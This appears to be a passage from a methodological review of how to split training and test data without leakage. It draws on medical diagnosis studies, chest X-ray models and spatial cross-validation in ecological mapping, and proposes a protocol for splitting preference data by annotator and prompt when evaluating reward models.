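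Little was right, however, that Saeb and colleagues had only indirect evidence that classifiers were recognising people. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, using EEG from 63 people, 33 of them with depression. When segments of the same recordings were in both the training and test sets, a classifier trained only to recognise individuals separated the depressed people from the healthy ones perfectly (AUC 1.000). An ordinary depression classifier had an AUC of 0.9996 on that split and 0.939 when no person was in both sets. Recognising people was therefore enough to produce a perfect score, but the ordinary classifier may also have learned something real about depression.

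Little's strongest objection is that a subject-wise split leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of disease and still pass a test on new people from the same study. Readers may then trust the result because the researchers used the approved split. Varoquaux agreed that researchers can measure a confound by changing the split but can't remove it that way, and described a study that predicted age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, which blurs the images, so the researchers also tested on a subset in which age and movement were unrelated.

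Varoquaux also advised against leaving out one record or person at a time, a common practice in medical imaging, because a tiny test set gives a poor measure of error. The usual recommendation is to hold out 10 to 20% of the data and repeat this with many splits. With 30 patients, that means three to six at a time.

Saeb and colleagues replied that a record-wise split of a small study could make it seem possible to diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. They conceded that even a subject-wise score can be too high if developers keep adjusting a model after looking at the test results. But they urged researchers not to use record-wise splits for diagnosis, and said they would like to bet against any start-ups that resulted from doing so.

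They were right about new patients. Little's practical suggestion to run both splits and look for the cause of any gap also holds up.

### Diagnosis and prognosis

Saeb and colleagues use "diagnosis" to mean judging a new patient, which calls for a subject-wise split. They use "prognosis" to mean predicting the future state of a patient whose past the model has learned from, and for this they would split each patient's records by date. A random split is wrong for prognosis too, because it puts some of each patient's later records in the training data.

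In *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) reverse this pairing, suggesting that a record-wise split might suit diagnosis at a particular visit and a subject-wise split would suit prognosis over time. The words "diagnosis" and "prognosis" are a poor guide to choosing a split. Doctors also use "prognosis" for a new patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, and a model predicting that risk has no history of the patient to learn from. It is safer to ask which labelled records the model will have when somebody uses it.

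| Intended use | Suitable split |
|---|---|
| Diagnose a new patient | Keep each patient's records together |
| Predict a new patient's ten-year risk | Keep each patient's records together |
| Follow the symptoms of a known patient | Train on each patient's earlier records and test on later ones |
| Diagnose patients at a new hospital | Keep each hospital's records together |

### A model that recognised the hospital

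In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed why splitting data by patient may not be enough. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), keeping all of each patient's images on the same side of the split. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions but 0.815 on patients from a third, Indiana University's network.

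About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A separate network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

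AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the combined test set, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from the NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. The model's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH. Its AUC of 0.815 at Indiana was no worse than either. The larger fault was in the combined AUC of 0.931, which overstated how well the model told patients apart at its own hospitals, although people often cite the study as an example of a model that failed at a new one.

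There was some real loss too. A model trained only on Mount Sinai data scored 0.802 there but only 0.717 at the NIH, and one trained only on NIH data scored 0.750 there but only 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

Zech and colleagues then drew 10,000 patients from each institution, varying the pneumonia rate in each group while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

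| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC at the two together | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model scored higher on patients from its training hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was equally common at the training hospitals, the model scored almost the same there as at Indiana. Its Indiana score was lower in every version with unequal rates, which suggests that relying on the hospital made the model worse at reading X-rays, though each of those scores is uncertain by about 0.09 either way.

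Even one hospital can contain several sources of data. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones every time, because the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. Testing at a new hospital doesn't catch every problem either. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A model that relies on the tube could pass tests at new hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

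### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Testing a model at one new hospital doesn't show whether that hospital is typical. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend internal-external cross-validation when data come from several hospitals, regions or studies. Researchers build the final model on all the data. To estimate how well it will perform at new hospitals, they leave out one hospital, repeat every step of the model-building on the rest, and test the resulting model on the hospital they left out. They do this for each hospital in turn, then combine the scores in a meta-analysis that also estimates how much performance varies between hospitals.

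The developers of a model that predicts which adults with covid-19 will deteriorate did this with 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This is good evidence that the model would perform similarly in another UK region, but weaker evidence that it would do so in another country, where hospitals may admit different patients and treat them differently. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* (2026) applied the same method to Norway's four health regions and a fifth group of private hospitals. The researchers tuned their machine-learning model's settings separately in each round, so the held-out group could not influence them.

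Collins and colleagues are as critical of random splits as Saeb and colleagues, but mostly for other reasons. In a small dataset, a random split leaves too little data for both training and testing. In a very large one, the two parts differ only by chance, so the test adds almost nothing. Researchers who dislike the result can also split again until they get a better one. Collins and colleagues object to calling any model "validated" because its performance will vary with the place, the patients and the year.

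### What medical journals ask authors to report

Medicine has turned some of these lessons into checklists called TRIPOD, short for "transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis", first published in 2015. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, added a version for data from several hospitals, regions or studies. Researchers following it should report performance overall and in each cluster, with uncertainty intervals, and the variation between clusters. Zech and colleagues would have to report their 0.931 beside the 0.805 and 0.733. But this version explicitly excludes repeated measurements of the same person, the case Saeb and colleagues studied.

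*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2015 checklist with a 27-item one that also covers machine learning. Authors should state who will use the model and for which patients, where the training and test data came from, how they divided the data, and how the two sets differ. They should also give results for important subgroups. According to the glossary, no participant should be in both the training and the test data. However, authors need to report variation between hospitals only if they examined it, so a study can comply without examining it.

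TRIPOD+AI covers what authors report, not how they run a study, so a paper can follow it fully and describe a bad split between training and test data. Disclosure would still be an improvement where readers often can't tell whether the same patients were in both sets, as in the handwriting studies.

TRIPOD+AI was written without large language models in mind, although it says many of its principles will probably apply to them. One item is particularly relevant to preference data, where every label is somebody's judgement. Under this item, when an outcome depends on human judgement, researchers should describe the qualifications and demographic characteristics of the people who judged it.

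## What did ecology learn from testing far from the training data?

Ecologists who make maps with machine learning have to decide how far from the training data to test, and they disagree about it. A patch of forest can be one kilometre from the nearest training point or five hundred, whereas a patient is either in the training data or not. The same question of distance arises for test prompts, which can be more or less similar to those in training.

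Nearby places tend to be alike, which ecologists call spatial autocorrelation. If one hectare of forest holds many large trees, the next probably does too, because the two share soil, rainfall and a history of logging. With a random split, most test points are close to training points, so a model can score well by repeating the values from those nearby points.

### A forest map that worked only near its data

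*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) examines maps of forest biomass, the weight of the trees on each hectare. Scientists use these maps to estimate how much carbon a forest stores. The data came from logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries, which after filtering covered 28,225 one-kilometre squares. The researchers trained a random forest to predict biomass from 36 variables, nine from satellite images and the rest describing climate, terrain and soil.

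They first divided the squares into ten folds at random. They then grouped the squares by location into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. They chose that size because biomass values were correlated up to about 120 km apart. R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Test | R² | Error (tonnes per hectare) |
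|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

On held-out clusters, the error with all 36 variables was only about 5% lower than with a constant guess.

A square at the edge of a held-out cluster may still be close to training data, so Ploton and colleagues ran a second test. They predicted one square at a time after deleting every training square within a set distance, called a buffer, which they widened from 0 to 150 km in 10 km steps. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. This curve is more useful than a single score because readers can look up the accuracy at the distance that matters to them. Ploton and colleagues used it to map the expected R² across the region, based on each square's distance from the nearest inventory.

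Deleting a test square's neighbours from the training data can also delete the only examples from a similar climate, which would make the test harder because the conditions are unfamiliar. To limit this, the researchers excluded any test square with a value outside the range left in the training data after applying the widest buffer. That check misses new combinations of familiar values, such as a place that is both unusually high and unusually wet, so unfamiliar conditions may still account for some of the fall in performance.

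### Why map coordinates did just as well

Ploton and colleagues also trained a random forest on latitude and longitude alone. Its accuracy was very similar to the full model's and fell in the same way as the buffer grew. Because coordinates don't describe anything that makes trees grow, a model can only use them to predict values similar to those in nearby training squares.

The full model seems to have done the same thing indirectly. When the researchers trained a model to predict a square's coordinates from the 36 variables, its error was about 25 km. The mix of temperature, rainfall and terrain was distinctive enough to reveal roughly where a square was, much as a crowdworker's spelling and favourite topics can reveal who wrote a prompt. A published world map of nematode worms had a similar weakness. Its reported R² was 0.86 with 73 predictors, and Ploton and colleagues reached 0.8 on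 the same data with coordinates alone.

A standard check failed to reveal the problem. Ecologists often examine a model's residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. If a model has missed something that varies from place to place, it will predict too much in one district and too little in another, so neighbouring residuals will be alike. Ploton and colleagues found no such pattern in the residuals from the random folds, because the model had already learned the local pattern from neighbouring training squares. The check therefore could not distinguish a good model from one that had memorised its surroundings.

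The result concerns one set of satellite variables, averaged over ten years, and the overfitting was less obvious with linear models. The researchers claim that earlier carbon maps are probably no better than simple interpolation between the measured points, but not that the maps are wrong.

### Blocks by place, time, group and ancestry

In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) explain that ecological records can be alike because of time, membership of a group such as a herd, or shared ancestry between species, as well as location. They recommend keeping related records together in blocks, such as a region, a run of years, a herd or a branch of the evolutionary tree.

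They also separate two reasons why a prediction may be hard. The record may come from a new source, such as an unfamiliar herd, or the prediction may require extrapolation to conditions that the training data don't cover, such as a hotter climate. Predicting under familiar conditions is interpolation. Their guidance on estimating each kind of error covers four cases.

| Error to estimate | Records are independent | Records share a place, time, group or ancestry |
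|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Split at random | Block by the shared source |
| Extrapolation | Block by conditions | Block by both |

A random split can still be fair in the right-hand column if the model will only make predictions for the places or groups it trained on.

Roberts and colleagues show how to find the right level for a block in one of their case studies. They used satellite tracking to model which habitats 43 female elk in Alberta chose. When they split the recorded positions at random, the model appeared to perform outstandingly. Its score dropped noticeably when they kept all of each elk's positions in the same fold. It fell no further when they also made sure that elk in different folds had ranges that didn't overlap. The positions therefore needed to be grouped by individual animal, but elk that shared ground didn't need to share a block.

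Roberts and colleagues simulated 100 landscapes on a 50-by-50 grid to check whether blocking estimates a model's error accurately, and doesn't merely give a lower score. They trained a model on one landscape and took its error on the other 99 as the true error. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) extended the simulation in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* and reported each method's results averaged over many of its settings.

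| Test | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Same data for training and testing | 0.189 |
| Random folds | 0.440 |
| Square blocks | 0.664 |
| Clusters of neighbouring cells | 0.743 |
| True error on new landscapes | 0.715 |

Random folds underestimated the error by more than a third. Folds made from clusters gave estimates that were close to the true error on average, but individual estimates varied widely, and only 37% of them fell in the range that contained 90% of the true errors.

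Buffers around single test points worked well for Roberts and colleagues but gave an average error of only 0.429 for Mahoney and colleagues. This may be because Mahoney and colleagues appear to have calculated a root mean squared error for each fold and then averaged over folds. When a fold contains one point, that figure is the size of the point's error, and the average size of normally distributed errors is about 20% lower than their root mean square. With this method, a perfect buffer would have scored about 0.57 instead of 0.715.

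Random folds can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. In another simulation, Roberts and colleagues generated data on 50 related species from a known formula, then tried to identify that formula among eight candidates. Blocking by ancestry did much better than random folds and the other methods that ignored ancestry, which picked the right formula only 12 to 18% of the time and more often chose one that was too complex.

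### When blocks make the test too hard

A large block can contain all the examples of some condition. If every mountain in a dataset lies in the north-west, a model tested on the north-west must predict mountain forests after training only on lowland ones. That test is fair if the model will be used that way, but too harsh if its training data will always include mountains. Roberts and colleagues warn that blocking can therefore overstate interpolation error. They advise making blocks no larger than necessary, training on as much data as possible, and spreading the range of conditions evenly across folds.

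It is hard to know how large the blocks need to be. When Roberts and colleagues studied where Douglas firs grow in western North America, residuals at sites more than about 220 km apart were unrelated, but accuracy kept falling as they moved the test data much further away. They think the most likely cause is that competition, disease and local adaptation differ between distant regions. A researcher who chose the block size from the residuals would have missed this further drop in accuracy.

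The landscape simulation avoids the problem because it defines true error as the error in predicting an entirely new landscape. The model never has training data nearby, so a method that removes nearby data ought to do well. Most maps, however, cover the area where the data came from.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object to the blocks and buffers on exactly this ground. They define the accuracy of a map as an average over all N of its cells:

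RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (predicted value − true value)²].

A map's average error should include cells near training points and cells far from them in their actual proportions. Suppose 70% of a map's cells are near training data, with an RMSE of 50 tonnes per hectare, and 30% are remote, with an RMSE of 80. The RMSE for the whole map is √(0.7 × 50² + 0.3 × 80²), or about 61. Testing only the remote cells would overestimate this error, and testing only the nearby cells would underestimate it.

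Their preferred test is a probability sample of the area that the map covers. The researcher selects test cells at random, with every cell having a known, nonzero chance of selection, and measures the true value at each selected cell. If the chances are equal, the sample's mean squared error is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error over the whole map. Some test cells will fall beside training points, but on average only in the same proportion as cells across the map. Autocorrelation doesn't bias the estimate, because random selection keeps it unbiased however the forest varies from place to place.

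When such a sample isn't feasible, Wadoux and colleagues think random folds are often acceptable. To compare methods of estimating error, they took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 by 1,642 km, and treated it as the truth. For each of three ways of sampling, they drew 500 training cells, trained a random forest, estimated its error by each method, and compared the estimates with the error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times.

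The probability sample was unbiased. Random folds were nearly unbiased when the training cells were spread evenly or at random, but too optimistic when the cells were clustered. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic under all three designs, and the buffer was the worst.

The size of the buffer explains much of this. Wadoux and colleagues excluded training data within 350 km of each test cell, following Ploton and colleagues, who set their buffer slightly beyond the range of autocorrelation. But with 500 training cells scattered at random over that area, an average map cell is only about 28 km from the nearest one. The test therefore measured predictions more than twelve times as far from the training data as the average map cell. This is good evidence against choosing a buffer from the range of autocorrelation alone, but weak evidence against testing at a distance when the map includes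 large areas without training data.

The central African measurements lie in dense patches with wide unsampled areas between them, like the clustered design where random folds failed in the Amazon. The R² of 0.53 is probably too high for a map of the whole region, and 0.14 is a fair figure only for places far from any inventory.

Wadoux and colleagues also question whether validating a model is any different from validating its map. Mahoney and colleagues argue that it is, because researchers often need to choose between models, or apply one to a new region, without a representative sample for testing.

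### Weighting the errors

De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, looked for a better method for clustered data. All four authors of the objection took part. They kept random folds but gave more weight to errors in thinly sampled areas:

RMSE = √(Σ wᵢeᵢ² / Σ wᵢ),

where eᵢ is the error at point i and wᵢ is 1 divided by the estimated density of sampling there. If a tenth of an area holds 90% of the points, each point outside that tenth should count 81 times as much as a point inside it.

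One study tested weighting on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, with about 5,000 training points. Weighting was less biased than spatial blocks when the points were evenly spread or moderately clustered. When they were strongly clustered, weighting still left a substantial bias.

For their hardest design, they copied the layout of the central African data onto Europe. Spatial blocks gave the estimates closest to the true accuracy, though these were still biased, and most of the other estimates were far too optimistic. So critics of spatial cross-validation found it the least bad option for data arranged like those of Ploton and colleagues. Weighting can't help where a region has no points to weight, and in such cases De Bruin and colleagues recommend collecting more data or mapping a smaller area.

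### Matching the distances

Another reply is to choose test points that are as far from the training data as the places being mapped are. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) does this with an algorithm called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching.

1. Measure the distance from each map cell to the nearest training point. Let G_map(r) be the share of cells for which this distance is at most r.
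2. Measure the distance from each training point to its nearest fellow. If these distances are not significantly shorter than those in step 1, use ordinary random folds and stop.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters by location. Try up to 100 different numbers of clusters, from a few large ones to many tiny ones.
4. For each attempt, merge the clusters into k folds.
5. For each set of folds, measure the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point in the other folds. Let G_test(r) be the share of held-out points for which this distance is at most r.
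6. Calculate W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr, and keep the folds with the smallest W.

W is the area between the two curves. If every held-out point were 20 km closer to training data than its corresponding map cell, W would be 20 km. Test distances get shorter as the clusters become smaller and more numerous, so the search usually finds an intermediate clustering whose test distances resemble the map's.

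Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on a simulated variable in Spain and Portugal, with 100 training points arranged in five ways. It gave reliable estimates for all five, while random folds failed on clustered data and spatial folds usually overstated the error. Estimates also tended to be better when W was smaller, and W explained at least 60% of the variation in how far they were from the true error. In a second simulation, on European biomass, W explained only 28%, and the method underestimated the error for strongly clustered points. They suggest that differences in conditions may matter at that scale, as well as distance on the ground.

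To use the method, researchers must know in advance which area the model will map. The method ignores direction, and it can't create test distances longer than the training data allow. Another version measures distance in climate and other predictors, but Linnenbrink and colleagues call it experimental. They still prefer a probability sample where possible.

### When there is no independent sample

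In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) argue that interpolation and extrapolation are the ends of a continuum, and that most maps fall between them. They use the term "prediction-domain adaptive evaluation" for methods that fit the test to the area of use, either by matching distances or by weighting errors.

They repeated the Amazon experiment with four arrangements of training points: random, biased towards some areas, clustered, and confined to a different region from the one to be mapped. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three. For the separate region, both distance matching and spatial folds were too optimistic, because no way of splitting the training data could reproduce conditions that were absent from all of it. The simulation code is public, but two of the three authors had helped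 to develop the matching method, so a test by its critics would be useful.

For places unlike the training data, they recommend reporting no score. They identify these places using the "area of applicability", which measures how much each map cell's predictors differ from the training data and excludes cells that differ more than the test points did during cross-validation. The accuracy estimates were closer to the true accuracy inside this area. Random folds on clustered data produce a high score but a small area, because they never test the model on anything very different.

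Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer also recommend a separate test set, split from the training data by the same logic, because folds that a developer has used for tuning are no longer a fair test.

### What carries over to preference data

The elk comparison doesn't depend on locations, and it applies to annotators almost unchanged. A developer could first split the data so that each annotator's records stay together, then split it again so that all annotators recruited by the same firm stay together. If accuracy fell again, either the recruiting firm affects the records, or the second split removed some kinds of request from training.

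For reward models, the closest equivalent to the coordinates-only model would be a control that receives only the annotator's identity, the topic of the prompt and the length of each reply. If this control predicted held-out preferences about as well as a full reward model, the full model's score would be poor evidence that it could evaluate the content of replies.

The case for probability sampling applies well to AI assistants. The requests an assistant will receive are the equivalent of the map. If most of them resemble the training prompts, a test made only of strange requests will make the assistant look worse than its users find it. A company that keeps logs can draw a random sample of requests far more cheaply than a forester can visit random points in the Congo basin. But the sample describes past users, and it is no longer a probability sample if many of the chosen users decline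 to judge the replies. Outside researchers usually have no logs.

If one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, a simple random sample of 5,000 will probably contain none. The company can sample suspicious requests at a higher rate, as long as it knows the rate and weights the results accordingly. Even then, dangerous help on subjects far from the training data may barely affect the average, so the company also needs to test harmlessness on those subjects.

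Distance is much harder to transfer to text. Foresters can all measure it in kilometres, but the distance between two prompts depends on how the researcher represents them. "How do I shoot a wedding?" and "How do I shoot a pheasant?" are close in wording but far apart in meaning. A buffer that removes every training prompt with a similarity above 0.6 to a test prompt will therefore remove different prompts under different representations, so curves drawn using different representations can't be compared.

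Ecologists have the same difficulty when they measure distance by anything other than geography. Roberts and colleagues point out that dissimilarity between sets of predictors is hard to quantify, because there are many predictors and some matter more than others. For text, a researcher could at least measure how far test prompts are from the training data under several representations, and see which one shows the steadiest fall in accuracy as distance grows. If accuracy doesn't fall under any of them, either the model generalises well or none of the representations captures what it relies on.

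Neighbouring squares of forest hold similar amounts of biomass, but two similar prompts needn't have similar preference labels, because the label depends on which replies the annotator saw. Instead, the annotator's taste carries over from one record to another, and it can link records on unrelated topics. A buffer based on the prompt would miss those links, as a search for repeated text does.

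## How should preference data be split, and what should be reported?

The right split depends on which sources will be new when people use the model. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies this rule to text classifiers. Researchers should keep all of a person's texts on the same side of the split if the classifier will be used on texts from new people, but may not need to if it will only be used on texts from people already in the data.

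### The protocol

This protocol is a proposal, though researchers in medicine, ecology and biology already follow most of its steps separately.

1. State the intended use: who will write the prompts, on what subjects and over what period, and who will judge the replies.
2. List the sources: every annotator, user, prompt, template, topic, reply-writing model and judge behind more than one record, at every stage of training.
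3. Decide which of these sources will be new in the intended use.
4. Split the data on those sources before the first stage of training.
5. Count the sources that cross the split. The count must be zero for every kind of source that will be new.
6. Report the scores on a random split and on the group-disjoint split side by side, with equal training sizes, the number of sources in each test set, and an interval that allows for that number.

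Developers have to split the data before any training begins because a chatbot is trained in several stages. Suppose a developer keeps 20 people's labels out of the reward model's training data but uses their prompts when training the language model against that reward model. A win rate on those prompts then measures how well the language model answers requests it has already trained on. Few companies would train a large model twice to avoid this, but they could permanently keep a small group of people's data out of every stage.

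The count in step 5 is Kirin's rule, and it misses any overlap that the identifiers don't show. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* (2024) tested the equivalent rule on a public database of protein structures. When the researchers split interactions by their individual codes, 86% of the test interactions leaked from the training data. Splitting by database entry still left 65%, because separate entries can be almost identical. For example, ten entries record the same pair of proteins with single mutations. In preference data, one worker may have two accounts, or two prompts with different codes may differ by a word, so the count should include near-copies.

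Developers should also count test pairs whose two replies are identical in the model's input, because these pairs can make the score too low even when the split is sound. Kirin's July correction cut off every conversation after 384 tokens. In 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, this removed the only part where the replies differed, and the scoring rule treated each of those pairs as an error. Keeping the end of the text and counting ties as half right raised accuracy on the same split from 56.5% to 60.6%.

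Step 6 follows Little's advice to medical researchers to run both splits. Researchers should report which split produced each number, since one study may use several. For example, Verhoeven and colleagues split by user when they measured memorization but by preference pair wherever else they needed held-out data.

A developer can train two models on equal amounts of data, one with other records from the test annotators and one without, and score both on the same comparisons. Using the same comparisons keeps differences in difficulty out of the gap between the two scores. This is close to Geva's augmentation test.

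### Which split fits which claim

| Claim | What to keep out of training | What training and test may share |
|---|---|---|
| The model works for new users | Every record from each test user | Topics, templates and the models that wrote the replies |
| It will work for known users later | Each user's most recent records | The users and their usual topics |
| It stays harmless on new topics | Every record on each test topic, with rewordings and translations | Annotators, if the same people will set the standard in use |
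| New judges prefer it | The test judges' labels and replies, and those of closely related models | Prompts, if people will keep sending similar ones |

The table is also a proposal, but its first row is common practice among researchers who personalise reward models. *PerSPL* (2026), for example, trains on all its known users together, adapts to each new user using a few of that user's choices, and reports accuracy separately for known and new users. On its Chatbot Arena data, it had 25 labelled pairs from each known user and 12 from each new one.

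Even in this row, "new users" can mean a narrow group. *One Adapts to Any* dropped PRISM users with fewer than six conversations, which left 1,287 people. On the Reddit summaries, it dropped everyone with fewer than 50 labels, which left 40 people. Its accuracy on new users was therefore measured on people willing to do a fair amount of labelling. An assistant's typical new user may ask one question and leave, so researchers should report whom they excluded.

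For known users, the split should follow the calendar, as it does when medical researchers predict a known patient's future symptoms.

The last row requires a record of what each judge did. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models rank long research reports, provides such a record. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which supplied most of its labels, are not among the 19 models it evaluates. GPT-4.1 is among them, and the paper discloses that it helped with an early stage of scoring for some items. For a claim about new judges, a developer would also need to disclose whether the tested model had trained on any judge's replies.

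*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, keeps its training reward separate from its evaluators. The reward checks whether the text in an image matches the prompt, and the researchers used three other automatic evaluators only at test time. They also reported human preferences, but these all came from one of the paper's authors, on 30 prompts, so they can't show how much people's preferences differ.

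Asking one judge model repeatedly doesn't solve that problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings on one benchmark carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so ten unrelated judges would be much more informative.

### When sources cross

Sources of leakage can be nested or crossed. In HH-RLHF they are nested: each comparison belongs to one conversation and each conversation to one crowdworker, so holding out a worker also holds out all of that worker's conversations. If many annotators judge each prompt and each annotator judges many prompts, the sources are crossed, and holding out some annotators still leaves every prompt in training.

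Biologists who predict whether two proteins will bind have the same problem, because each protein appears in many pairs. *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (Park and Marcotte, 2012) sorts test pairs into three classes. In C1, both proteins also appear in the training data, but not as this pair. In C2, only one does, and in C3, neither does.

All seven prediction methods tested on yeast and human data performed significantly differently across the classes. More than 99% of the pairs in random test sets were C1, but of the 240.8 million possible pairs of human proteins, only 19.2% were C1, while 49.2% were C2 and 31.6% were C3. Random splits therefore barely measured performance on C2 and C3 pairs, which make up most of the possible uses.

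Later methods show the same pattern. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports an AUC of 0.82 on the yeast data for both random cross-validation and C1, but 0.62 on C2 and 0.61 on C3. *SPRINT* compared five methods on Park and Marcotte's data and found that results were similar for random cross-validation and C1, worse on C2, and worse still on C3.

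Park and Marcotte recommend a separate score for each class. They accept a random split if only C1 matters and researchers state this. When a pair combines two different kinds of things, such as a protein and a drug, they call for four scores, because either one can be new while the other is known. Preference data also combine two kinds of things, annotators and prompts, so they need four scores too.

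Take 50,000 comparisons, with annotators and prompts assigned independently, and hold out 20% of each.

| | Known prompts (80%) | New prompts (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known annotators (80%) | 32,000, for training | 8,000 |
| New annotators (20%) | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the data, or 2,000 comparisons, have both a new annotator and a new prompt. Another 16,000 have only one of the two. These must stay out of training, or a held-out annotator or prompt would appear there, but the developer can use them to compute two of the four scores. For the score on familiar annotators and familiar prompts, the developer can hold out 2,000 of the remaining 32,000 comparisons at random and train on the other 30,000. All four scores then come from one trained model, so the training size is the same for each.

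To get a single figure, a developer can weight the four scores by how often each case will occur in use. If almost every user will be new but a third of the requests will be familiar, most of the weight goes to the bottom row of the table.

Holding out an additional source makes the strictest test smaller. With a third independent source, such as the model that wrote the replies, 0.8³ of the comparisons (25,600) remain for training and 0.2³ (400) are new in all three ways. The other 24,000 fall into mixed cells. Even with 400 independent comparisons, a score of 65% is uncertain by almost 5 points either way. Developers should therefore hold out only the sources that will be new in the intended use.

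Rotating the held-out groups recovers some of the lost data. With five groups of annotators and five of prompts, 25 rounds of training would test every comparison once with its annotator and prompt both new to the model. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each dataset, but their models were small, and they cite the cost of training as the reason for not using more splits. A plan that needs fewer rounds is to hold out the first group of annotators with the first group of prompts, then the second with the second, and so on. Five rounds then test every annotator and produce 10,000 comparisons with both annotator and prompt new.

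PRISM has no data for new annotators on known prompts because its users wrote their own prompts. *LoRe* avoided this problem in one experiment by simulating its users. It set aside 1,000 of 10,402 prompts for testing and scored both known and new users on them. Community Alignment makes a similar test possible with real people. At least ten annotators judged each of its 2,582 shared prompts, which gives at least 25,820 comparisons. Holding out 20% of the annotators and 20% of the prompts would leave about 16,500 comparisons for training and about 1,000 in which both are new, if the assignments of annotators to prompts are close to independent.

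### Grouping prompts without labels

Annotators usually have identifiers, but there may be no record of which prompts share a topic or template. The developer then has to infer the groups. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for biological molecules that could also work for prompts. The method measures how different the records are and links any two within a chosen distance of each other. Records connected by a chain of links form one group, and each group goes entirely into training or test.

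Chains of linked questions can grow very long. A question about kitchen knives may link to one about hunting knives, which links to one about hunting rifles. Lavertu and colleagues warn that one group can grow to include the whole dataset, making a balanced split impossible. They address this by dividing large groups into tightly linked communities, splitting on those, and deleting any training record that still has a link to a test record. This removes little data because the communities have few links between them.

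In their trial on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, this split gave lower scores than a random split or an older clustering method. They call the lower scores more realistic, which is right if the model will be used on new peptide families. But a lower score isn't always more accurate, as the dispute over forest maps showed. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* presents a similar tool for models meant to work on data unlike their training data. For an assistant that will mostly receive familiar requests, the ecologists' distance matching is a better guide.

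For text, a developer could try several distances and several ways of representing the prompts, and report how the score changes. Lavertu and colleagues also report how similar each test record is to its nearest training record, a check that Sencar and colleagues applied to prompts. This check takes little effort and works with any split.

### Tuning inside the training groups

The data that developers use to choose among model settings need the same kind of split. If the development set shares annotators with the training set, tuning will favour whichever model best identifies the annotators. The final test on new annotators would still give an unbiased score, but the developer would have chosen the model badly.

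The developer should first set the test groups aside, then split the remaining groups by the same rule. Lavertu and colleagues split twice in this way. *PersRM-R1* (2025), a study of reward models for personal writing styles, also used separate authors for its training, development and test sets, and it tested on kinds of writing absent from training, such as blog articles and chat logs.

In the example with 50,000 comparisons, holding out another 20% of the remaining annotators and 20% of the remaining prompts would cut the training set from 32,000 to 20,480. It would leave 1,280 development comparisons whose annotator and prompt are both absent from the training set. Once the settings are fixed, the developer can train again on all 32,000, so the smaller training set affects only the tuning.

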